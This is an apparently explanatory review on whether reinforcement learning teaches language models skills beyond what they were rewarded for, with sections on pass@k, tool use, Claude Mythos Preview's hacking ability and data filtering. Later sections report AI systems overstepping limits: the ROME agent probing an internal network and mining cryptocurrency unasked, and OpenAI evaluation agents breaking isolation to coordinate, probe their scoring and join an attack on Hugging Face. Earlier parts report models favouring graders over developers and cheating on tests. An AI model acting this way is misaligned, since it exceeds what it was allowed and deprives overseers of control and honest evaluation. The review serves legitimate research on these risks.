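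Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research developed a more systematic test, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, graders rewarded one way of writing a list in computer code while the developers preferred another. The second set reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the first style, $f$:

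$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$G_f$ means the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the developers prefer the alternative. If the first copy used the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. If both copies followed the developers instead, the gap would be negative. Using opposite preferences matters because a model that has read a lot about one style may use it more often for that reason alone.

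Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities. The grader gap tended to grow during training. It stayed close to zero when the documents set other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. In later versions, honesty was also more likely to depend on the model's beliefs about the grader, for example when it had promised not to use a forbidden tool.

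To check that the measure works, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The cheating model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Working out what a grader will reward may count as a general skill, since it would help with almost any graded task. Acting on that knowledge against the user's wishes is a disposition. Both could increase reward during training, because a model that satisfies the grader scores higher whenever the grading criteria conflict with the instructions. However, the o3 run covered more than one domain, so this is evidence about reinforcement learning in general, not about narrow training.

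The effect may not be universal. For a course project, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to show which part of o3's training mattered, but it does show that rewarding checkable answers does not always produce a measurable tendency to follow the grader.

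### Tool use that developers train on purpose

Developers train language models directly to use search engines, databases and other software. If general skills followed reliably from narrow training, they could instead reward a model for mathematics and expect it to learn to use these tools. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers turned the base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base into an assistant.

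Training began with about 9 million examples for the model to imitate. The largest category, 39.6% of the examples, showed an agent using tools for general tasks, and another 6.1% showed one working on software. The model then went through separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, programming and following instructions, followed by three more for general tool use, software work and web search. A final round trained it on preferences about open-ended answers.

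After the rounds for reasoning, programming and instructions, the model scored 74.0% on a simulated customer service test in which it had to use a shop's software. The round for general tool use raised this to 83.8%. On a broader test of tool use, its score rose from 35.0% to 42.8%.

These gains show that the earlier training had left room for improvement. They do not rule out a contribution from reasoning rewards to tool use, because the model had already imitated millions of examples of tool use, and Chang and colleagues mostly tested each round only on the skills it was meant to improve. To measure any contribution, they would have had to score tool use before and after the reasoning round.

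Training a skill directly may also be more efficient than waiting for it to appear. Chang and colleagues say that the imitation stage established the model's broad abilities and the later rounds refined them. In most of those later rounds, they removed problems that the model never solved. Removing such problems makes sense, since Lu's smallest model lost the habit of calculating when its calculations almost never earned a reward.

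Rufus-Air was deliberately trained to use tools. If it uses unfamiliar software well, that may be impressive transfer from the tools it practised with, but it is not evidence that tool use emerged from rewards for something else.

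## Whether training creates skills or draws out existing ones

Before it receives any reward, a base model has been trained on many worked solutions, computer programs and passages in which people correct their own mistakes. If programming or self-checking then becomes common under a narrow reward, training on that reward may have created the skill or only elicited it. If the model already had the skill, its more frequent use is weak evidence of what a narrow reward can create.

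The difference between creating a skill and drawing out an existing one is partly a matter of degree, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. But a solution that would turn up once in a billion attempts is useless in practice, so researchers ask how many attempts a model needs to find one.

### Success within many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

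$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts on a problem has a pass@100 of $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Researchers average this value over a set of problems, so pass@1 is the model's ordinary accuracy.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100 at the same time. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
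|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The model has become more than twice as accurate, but it can no longer solve problem B, and an ordinary test would show only the improvement.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions that other developers had trained with rewards for correct answers in mathematics. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of questions about images gave similar results, although the starting models in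 those tests could already follow instructions. When the researchers trained a model themselves, the share of training problems it solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model might have caught up by luck, since bad reasoning sometimes produces the right number. They read its solutions to the school mathematics questions that it got right less than 5% of the time. At least one solution was valid for 24 of these 25 questions. On a harder competition, the same was true of five questions out of six, leaving aside one unclear case. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

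They also checked whether the trained model's solutions looked like something the base model would write. For this they used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the $T$ tokens of an answer the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_T$, each based on the problem and the tokens before it, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

The trained model's answers had low perplexity for the base model, in the same range as the base model's own typical answers. This is weaker evidence than pass@k because it covers only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, and because perplexity averages over the whole answer. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one decisive step that the base model would take only one time in a million raises the perplexity by just 1.4%. Low perplexity can show that an answer is written in a way familiar to the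 base model, but it doesn't rule out a new idea.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current training of this kind does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1 still did much better than its base model when both were allowed many attempts, presumably because those solutions contained methods that the base model lacked.

### Longer training and wider sampling

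Researchers at Nvidia replied with ProRL (2025), a method for much longer reinforcement learning. They argued that base models catch up only in subjects they already know well, and that this training can substantially extend what a model can do in other subjects. Their starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The training was not narrow, since it covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions.

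Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this claim more strictly in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave the starting model and the second version of ProRL between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. Both models solved 2,388 of the questions at least once. ProRL alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved another 175.

Some of these differences are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in a thousand attempts on average, and two identical copies each get 1,024 attempts, there is a 46% chance that only one of them will solve it. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain why there were more than three times as many losses as gains. The 48 gains may also include questions the model could already solve very occasionally before training, since a model that fails 1,024 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to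 about 0.3%.

Results varied widely between tasks, which the totals don't show. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the questions at the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. This is a clear case of elicitation, though the practical improvement was large. On a leg-counting task, ProRL was ahead with one attempt (28% against 4%) but behind with 1,024 (30% against 40%). On three other tasks, including another version of graph colouring, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts the researchers tried.

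Familiarity with the subject may explain some of this variation. In MBZUAI's *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), researchers trained Qwen models on six domains. On a type of logic puzzle rare in pretraining text, the trained models solved problems that the base models could not solve within the attempts allowed. The larger model's score was still rising at 256 attempts, the most tested. This supports ProRL's argument about unfamiliar subjects, but the training included logic puzzles and so rewarded the skill directly.

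Models may also lose solutions because training samples too few answers. Suppose a correct approach appears in 0.1% of a model's answers. A sample of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of including it, and a sample of 512 has a 40% chance. If the sample misses the approach, an update that strengthens other correct answers can make it less likely. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BroRL* on a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 answers per problem. With 512 answers per problem, it began to improve again. They concluded that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning are limits of the sampling. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from 8 answers to 32, and the base model still overtook the trained one at large $k$. Higher accuracy after training with 512 answers also doesn't prove that the model can solve new problems, since accuracy can rise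 without any gain at large $k$.

Training for longer can make the narrowing worse. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with five common training methods, and accuracy rose for a while, then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to training that concentrates on one way of solving each problem until the others become inaccessible. When they suggested several approaches to each problem and kept any one from dominating, accuracy did not collapse. Models therefore commonly lose solutions during this kind of training, but the loss is probably avoidable.

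### Self-checking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Pass@k measures whether a model can solve a problem, but the debate about self-checking is about how the model does so. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an "aha moment" in the training of R1-Zero, when the model suddenly began to write "wait" more often as it reconsidered its work. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed by itself once it had the right incentives.

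The base model already reflected on its answers to some extent, so the training at most made an existing habit more common. It is also uncertain how much the habit helped. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* collected 100 of R1-Zero's answers to each of a set of questions and compared those with self-reflection to those without. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. But a model may be more likely to reflect when an attempt is going badly, so reflection could help even if the answers containing it are no more accurate than the rest. Deleting or preventing the reflection and then measuring accuracy would be a better test.

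DeepSeek also points to the increasing length of the answers, which it attributes solely to the model's own adaptation. But according to its paper, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped as a result.

The algorithm may also have contributed. It divides the training signal for each answer by the answer's length, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 1,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that this favours long wrong answers over short ones. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones. Yet the average correct answer grew about eightfold, from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and wrong answers grew by about the same factor. The bias is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

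There is better evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a model's existing habit of checking for errors. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether it wrote "wait", "actually" or a similar word within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the model used these words more readily overall, but its use of them also distinguished errors from correct steps better than before. However, a different training method applied to the same base model did not make "wait" more common.

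### What the starting model contributes

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) changed the starting model's habits and then measured how much it learned. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with $(30-25+3)\times 4$.

Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low scores on a set of puzzles. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Even before training, Qwen checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did.

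The researchers then trained Llama to imitate examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, after which it matched or exceeded Qwen. Llama did equally well when the examples showed the right habits but all their solutions were wrong. When the examples were the same length but filled with meaningless placeholders, it scored about 30–35%. These results rule out the correct answers and the extra length as causes of the improvement.

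In a model prepared with all four habits, reinforcement learning made two more common (checking and abandoning bad approaches) and two rarer (setting intermediate goals and working backwards). This fits selection, which can only favour traits that already occur in some answers. Later in its training, Qwen stopped writing that a result was too high and instead tried one combination after another. A count of checking phrases would have missed this unstated checking, so such counts can underestimate a skill as well as overestimate it.

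Gandhi and colleagues studied only two small models and one game, but their experiment is strong evidence that a missing habit can hold back learning. Llama acquired the habit through imitation rather than reward, and training with reward then built on it.

Mao and colleagues gave two checkpoints of an OLMo model the same stored answers and the same random rewards, and the checkpoints still improved by different amounts. Sampling a model's answers, even thousands of them, may therefore not reveal everything that its earlier training has prepared it to learn.

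### Running code without a reward for it

A language model that starts to use a calculator or run programs seems closer to the hide-and-seek agents with their ramps. In *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics and rewarded correct answers, with no examples of tool use and no reward for it. Whenever the model wrote a block of Python code, the system paused the text, ran the code and inserted the result so that the model could continue from there. The system also notified the model if it reached the limit on the number of runs.

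During training, the share of answers that used code first fell and then rose considerably. The researchers think the model's early programs were too poor to be worth writing. The number of correct answers with code rose along with the average reward. In one of the 7-billion-parameter models, 89% of answers eventually used code. In over 90% of the correct answers with code, the model ran the code only once, even when it could have run it more often.

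The table compares models trained with the same algorithm and the same problems. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests.

| Parameters | Code runs allowed in training | Code runs allowed in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 0 | 10.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 2 | 2 | 10.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 4 | 4 | 16.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 20 | 17.2% |
| 7 billion | 0 | 4 | 22.7% |
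| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 31.0% |

The small model that could run code only twice hardly did so and gained nothing. The larger model trained without the code tool also used it little when it became available during testing. This suggests that practice with working code mattered, not just access to it. The comparison is imperfect because the two larger models also had different limits during testing, and five of the seven tests have only about 30 problems each.

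Running code is a good example of an instrumental skill, but the training did not create it from nothing. Code use initially fell, which means the base model was already writing code. It had learned Python from its pretraining text, and the system ran the programs. The model still had to learn when a program would help, how to write one that worked and how to use the result.

The rise in code use may not depend entirely on the reward for correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations for why random rewards improve some Qwen models at mathematics. One is that clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the model, strengthens an existing tendency to reason in code. A run with random rewards and a working code tool would show how much of the rise came from this effect. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether the models would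 run code in other kinds of work.

### New combinations of old skills

Reinforcement learning could also produce new skills by combining ones the base model already has. This possibility has been a central question in the dispute during 2026, and the results conflict.

Several experiments found that practising skills separately is not enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), training raised a model's score on problems about rotating polygons by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but models had limited success in combining skills they had learned separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that models had to train on combined tasks to learn how operations on lists and other data structures interact.

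Even training on combined tasks can fail to teach models to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of algebra problems in which each problem used the previous answer. Models that had first imitated solutions to two-part chains learned to solve chains of three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Models that could solve the individual problems but had seen no chains beforehand did not improve at all. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with an earlier finding that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have.

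Part of the conflict may come from how often the starting model succeeds by accident. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes a chain of four steps in only 0.8% of its attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model has no successful attempts to learn from on problems just beyond its ability. It proposes adding outside structure, such as a curriculum, until rewards become informative.

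In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model learned most of a skill from worked examples, and reinforcement learning then added to it. The model had to apply four text operations in a row, such as shifting or rotating the letters. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. Training on worked combinations first raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. On an easier version, accuracy was 48% after the worked combinations and 61% after reinforcement learning.

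Other experiments suggest a larger role for reinforcement learning. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. Its success rate in training jumped after about 200 steps. It then solved 60–70% of problems with certain combinations it had never practised, such as a moving box with gravity, compared with almost none before training. It still solved almost no problems with qualitatively new kinds of motion. The researchers suggest that programs are easy to combine because the model can merge two pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning.

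*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) comes closest to separating a new skill from an old one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the number game Countdown but removed every puzzle whose solution had the form $A/B+C$, along with longer puzzles built on that form. The trained model still learned to use that form, first in three-number puzzles and then in four-number ones. The base model could also write such expressions, but it very rarely used them on the puzzles they solved, even with 512 times the training budget. Training taught the model to recognise when to use an expression it could already write, which is in practice a new skill, though still one for the same game.

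## Reports from frontier models and training runs

Researchers usually have to train the same model several times to tell a new skill from an old one, so most such experiments use small models and simple puzzles. A company can rarely afford to do this with its largest model. Most evidence about frontier models therefore comes from observation, when a developer or an outside tester notices a new ability and tries to work out where it came from.

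Reports on frontier models cover the most capable systems working on real software, which may show abilities that small models never do. But these reports usually lack a control, and developers publish so little about their training data and rewards that outsiders often can't tell whether a skill was rewarded. The reports are also selective. When a developer measures hundreds of abilities, some will improve faster than their trend by chance, and the developer will write about the one that improved sharply.

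### How well Claude Mythos Preview can hack

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. It decided not to release the model to the public, largely because the model was so good at hacking, and gave access only to selected organisations, most of which maintain important software. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), calls the hacking ability "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" means carried out over many steps with tools. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the restricted-access programme, relays a stronger statement from Anthropic's security testers that the company did not train the model to hack.

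Independent tests leave little doubt that the ability is real. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model with exercises that involve breaking into a practice system and retrieving hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a person about 20 hours.

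AISI reported that a later version of the model completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to them, so the results do not show that it could break into a well-defended system.

The next table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The first row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview and the second from AISI's first evaluation. The last two come from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). An exploit is a working attack that takes advantage of a flaw.

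| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step attack | 16 | 22 |
| Exploit a known flaw to run unauthorised code (ExploitGym, 898 flaws) | 15 | 157 |
| Run any code through a flaw in a browser component (ExploitBench, 41 flaws) | 0 | 21 |

A large difference between two models' scores can depend on a few test items. Wiblin (2026), in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time in a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 1% of the time. But Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. When the testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited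 one.

The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI is less certain about a jump in the ability to find flaws. Serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to the programme, so people were also spending far more on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one, after the maintainers had already used several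 AI tools on it. The jump is clearest in exploit development, so explanations of where the skill came from should concentrate there.

### The case for a by-product

Attacking software takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. A programmer who can trace a crash to a mistake in how a program handles memory already knows much of what an attacker needs to know. If training rewarded only ordinary programming, some ability to hack would be fairly near transfer, much nearer than from poker to mathematics.

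Mythos Preview improved at many other things. Anthropic's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to the model as it had before, depending on which point is used as the start of the change. Anthropic credits the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, but withholds the details as sensitive. An advance that made the model better at long technical tasks in general could have improved its hacking too.

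Models had been improving at hacking well before this one. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimates of growth in the length of security tasks that models can complete, measured by the time human experts take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. AISI cites results that imply a similar doubling time for software tasks, 4.2 months. The two abilities could have risen together because one is a by-product of the other, or because companies trained harder on both.

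Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source code without specific instructions or specialised knowledge from the testers. This is good evidence that the model did not depend on expert guidance during the test, but not evidence about what Anthropic had rewarded in training, since a model that had practised on security tasks would not need guidance either.

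### The case for targeted training

Sceptics suspect that Anthropic rewarded the model for security tasks directly. These tasks suit RLVR well because a program can check whether an attack worked, and there is an almost unlimited supply of public software to practise on. A company that trains coding agents already has most of the infrastructure for this training. The sceptics also argue that a sharp rise in one ability usually comes from training on that ability, whereas larger models and more text tend to improve all abilities moderately.

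The argument from the sharp rise is weaker than it looks, because a moderate improvement in general reliability could multiply success at long attacks by ten. Suppose that an exploit takes ten steps, that each step succeeds with probability $q$, and that one failure ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then $q^{10}$. If $q$ rises from 0.66 to 0.84, the chance of success rises from about 1.6% to 17.5%, which is close to the difference between Opus 4.6 (1.7%) and Mythos Preview (17.5%) on ExploitGym. This is a simplified model, since real exploits don't consist of ten equally difficult steps and a model can often recover from a mistake.

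Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) gives the sceptics better support. It described the hacking skills of the company's earlier models as by-products of developing generally useful assistants, and said the company no longer wanted to rely on general progress alone to help defenders. A small research team had therefore worked on making Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding flaws, fixing them and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The model solved 76.5% of a set of security challenges within ten attempts, about twice the rate of a model released seven months earlier. It also matched or beat the larger Claude Opus 4.1 at many security tasks.

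So Anthropic had deliberately improved at least some security skills in one of Mythos Preview's predecessors. The system card briefly describes Mythos Preview's training data as including public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It does not mention security tasks or rule them out. If those other models included Claude models trained on security tasks, some of their skill might have passed to Mythos Preview through the synthetic data, even if Mythos Preview itself was not rewarded for hacking.

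The two accounts may be compatible. The 2025 team avoided improvements that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If Anthropic kept to that policy, it may have rewarded Mythos Preview for finding and repairing flaws but never for exploiting them. The company could then truthfully say that it had not trained the model to attack software, and exploit development would be an unrewarded skill. But that skill would be close to ones that training had rewarded, so its appearance would not show that practice at ordinary programming was enough to produce it. Anthropic has not said whether the policy still applied.

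Mythos Preview may also have practised attacks without anyone intending it. In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, the ML researcher uberdavid speculates that the model built up security skills by cheating during training. A model that earns a reward by finding and violating a mistaken assumption in a training task is doing something similar to an attacker. Hacking would then be an instrumental skill. The researcher notes that Anthropic has not confirmed how it trained the model. Testing the idea would require finding out how often such cheating earned a reward and whether removing those episodes weakened the model's hacking.

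Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the one that partners received in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in security tests, and the later one was much better. The two versions are presumably the same size and learned from much the same text, so a large part of the final skill probably came from the later stages of training, where rewards usually play a large part. This makes it less likely that the skill came simply from a larger network, but the comparison doesn't show whether the rewards were for hacking or for programming.

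### What would settle the question

This case is strong on one of the four tests and weak or unknown on the others. Mythos Preview found flaws that the software's makers did not know about, so it can't have memorised them. In a separate evaluation, it exploited all 12 of the financial-program weaknesses tested, which had become public only after the models' training data ended. However, Opus 4.6 could already find flaws and occasionally exploit them, so the skill was not absent from Anthropic's earlier models. There is no comparison model, and what Mythos Preview's training rewarded is unknown. If it included security tasks, finding a previously unknown flaw would be a new example of a task the model had trained on.

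Anthropic could settle much of this by disclosing whether any training tasks rewarded the model for finding or exploiting a flaw, and what share of the training those tasks made up. Knowing how much of the synthetic data dealt with security would also help. The company says it has given outside reviewers additional detail about its research advances, so it could perhaps show them the list of tasks too.

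Even if the list included security tasks, it would not show how much they contributed. Anthropic would have to train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the security tasks and one with an equal amount of other programming work, and compare their hacking. If the second copy did nearly as well, the skill would be mostly a by-product. The experiment would take less computation with a smaller model, but that model might be too weak to develop exploits with either kind of training. Scores from versions saved before and after the reward training would help distinguish a new skill from one that the training only elicited, especially if the testers allowed many attempts.

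Anthropic trained Mythos Preview broadly rather than narrowly, first on a wide collection of text and then to be a general assistant. If hacking did emerge without a reward, that would be a reason to expect unplanned abilities from broad training, but an agent rewarded only for sorting invoices, for example, might still never learn to hack.

### The ROME agent's unauthorised actions

The dispute over Mythos Preview is about an ability that people asked the model to use, but ROME, a coding agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, took actions that nobody had requested. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes these actions, and the case became widely known in March 2026 through reports such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

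A security system at Alibaba Cloud flagged rule violations from the servers a team was using to train an agent. The activity included attempts to reach parts of the internal network and signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several runs. The researchers then compared the times of the warnings with their own records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the records showed that the agent itself had started the actions.

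These actions were neither part of the task instructions nor needed to complete the tasks. *Let It Flow* calls them "instrumental side effects" of using tools autonomously under reinforcement learning. There is little evidence either that the actions were instrumental or that the reward training produced them.

Mining cryptocurrency seems unlikely to help an agent earn a reward for repairing a program, and it would take computing power away from the task. Access to more of the network might help with some tasks, but the team says that the tasks did not need it. To show that the actions were instrumental, the researchers would have to find that the agent earned more reward in episodes with them than in similar episodes without them. Their account of the incident includes no such comparison.

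The actions could also have spread as hitchhiking traits, without being useful. In that case they should have become more common as training went on, but the researchers saw no clear pattern in when the violations occurred. This suggests that training was not steadily reinforcing them, but the evidence is weak because the security system may have missed many cases.

The agent could also have learned the actions before it received any reward. It started from a Qwen3 model, which had already learned from a large body of text. The developers' plan for its further training included:

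- about 500 billion tokens of data dominated by programming tasks, with some general reasoning and demonstrations of tool use;
- about 300 billion tokens of records in which stronger models, including Claude and a large Qwen coding model, worked in simulated computer systems;
- supervised fine-tuning on further examples of agents at work.

Reinforcement learning came after all this. The programming data drew on about a million public code repositories, and the team also collected examples of system administration from developer forums. Such sources commonly include instructions for running mining software and managing network connections, so the agent probably did not have to discover how to do either. At most, the reward training may have made it more likely to do them unasked.

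Even that isn't certain, because an agent that runs often enough will sometimes do very unlikely things. ROME's training used more than a million recorded episodes. If an agent took some unauthorised action once in 100,000 episodes, a million episodes would contain about ten cases, even if rewards had no effect on the rate. Some of the practice tasks may also have prompted the behaviour. They came from public software projects, and a file in one of them could have contained instructions or code that caused it. The team found that the agent started the actions itself, but this would also be true if it had followed such a file.

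The team could fairly easily have tested whether reinforcement learning caused the actions by running the same tasks, in a sealed environment, with versions of the agent saved before and at several points during training. If the actions had been absent at the start and become steadily more common, the training would be a likely cause. Training another copy for as long with rewards unrelated to success would have shown whether the reward for completing tasks mattered. The researchers mention neither comparison in their account of the incident.

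The team responded by creating tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of safe behaviour for later training. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the finished model can no longer be used to find out what the original training would have produced. The incident shows that a coding agent can take harmful actions that it was not asked to take and that its task does not require, but it is poor evidence that the agent learned to take them from a narrow reward.

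### Coordination among OpenAI's agents

In a larger incident in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a security evaluation at OpenAI began to communicate and divide up work, although nobody had told them to. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) inferred that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. The investigators had access to the agents' written reasoning, but there was so much of it that they relied heavily on AI tools, which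 often made mistakes. They did not study how OpenAI had trained the agents, so it remains unknown whether any earlier reward had favoured teamwork.

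## What this means for keeping a system narrow

Suppose a company wants an agent that sorts invoices and can do nothing else. Rewarding it only for sorting invoices does not guarantee this, especially if it starts from a language model trained on text about almost everything. The company can also choose the model's training data, remove unwanted skills after training, penalise unwanted behaviour during training, or limit the agent's memory, inputs and actions.

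### Removing training material

A model cannot memorise a fact it never reads. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biological knowledge related to making weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text without documents about this subject.

To find the documents, they used another language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 relevant texts. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version added a second check in the last stage of training, using a small network to sort through the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This check used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

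When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer to a question separately, they did no better than chance on the dangerous topics, with no visible damage to their other knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them on text about the missing subject, and the models remained substantially resistant to relearning it throughout 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Other protections usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these, scrambles the network's activity when a dangerous topic comes up. It quickly stopped working even when the retraining text had nothing to do with biology.

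Filtering did not stop the models from using the knowledge when someone supplied it. In another test, each of 1,000 questions came with a scientific paper summary that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. An agent with a search engine could find such papers itself. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together. The retraining in these tests used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, so a determined attacker could retrain a model for much longer.

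Filtering suits facts of this kind because a model can rarely work them out from anything else. Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training because anyone could download the finished model. It also trained a version with that material included and tested both on exploiting real software flaws.

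| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The released model therefore made 83% of the other version's improvement. This figure somewhat understates the effect of the cuts, because the last few tasks in a test are often the hardest. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model could not solve, from 9.5% to 19%. They also lowered its score below the 85.7% of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival model that people could already download. Moonshot had wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do, and on this comparison it succeeded.

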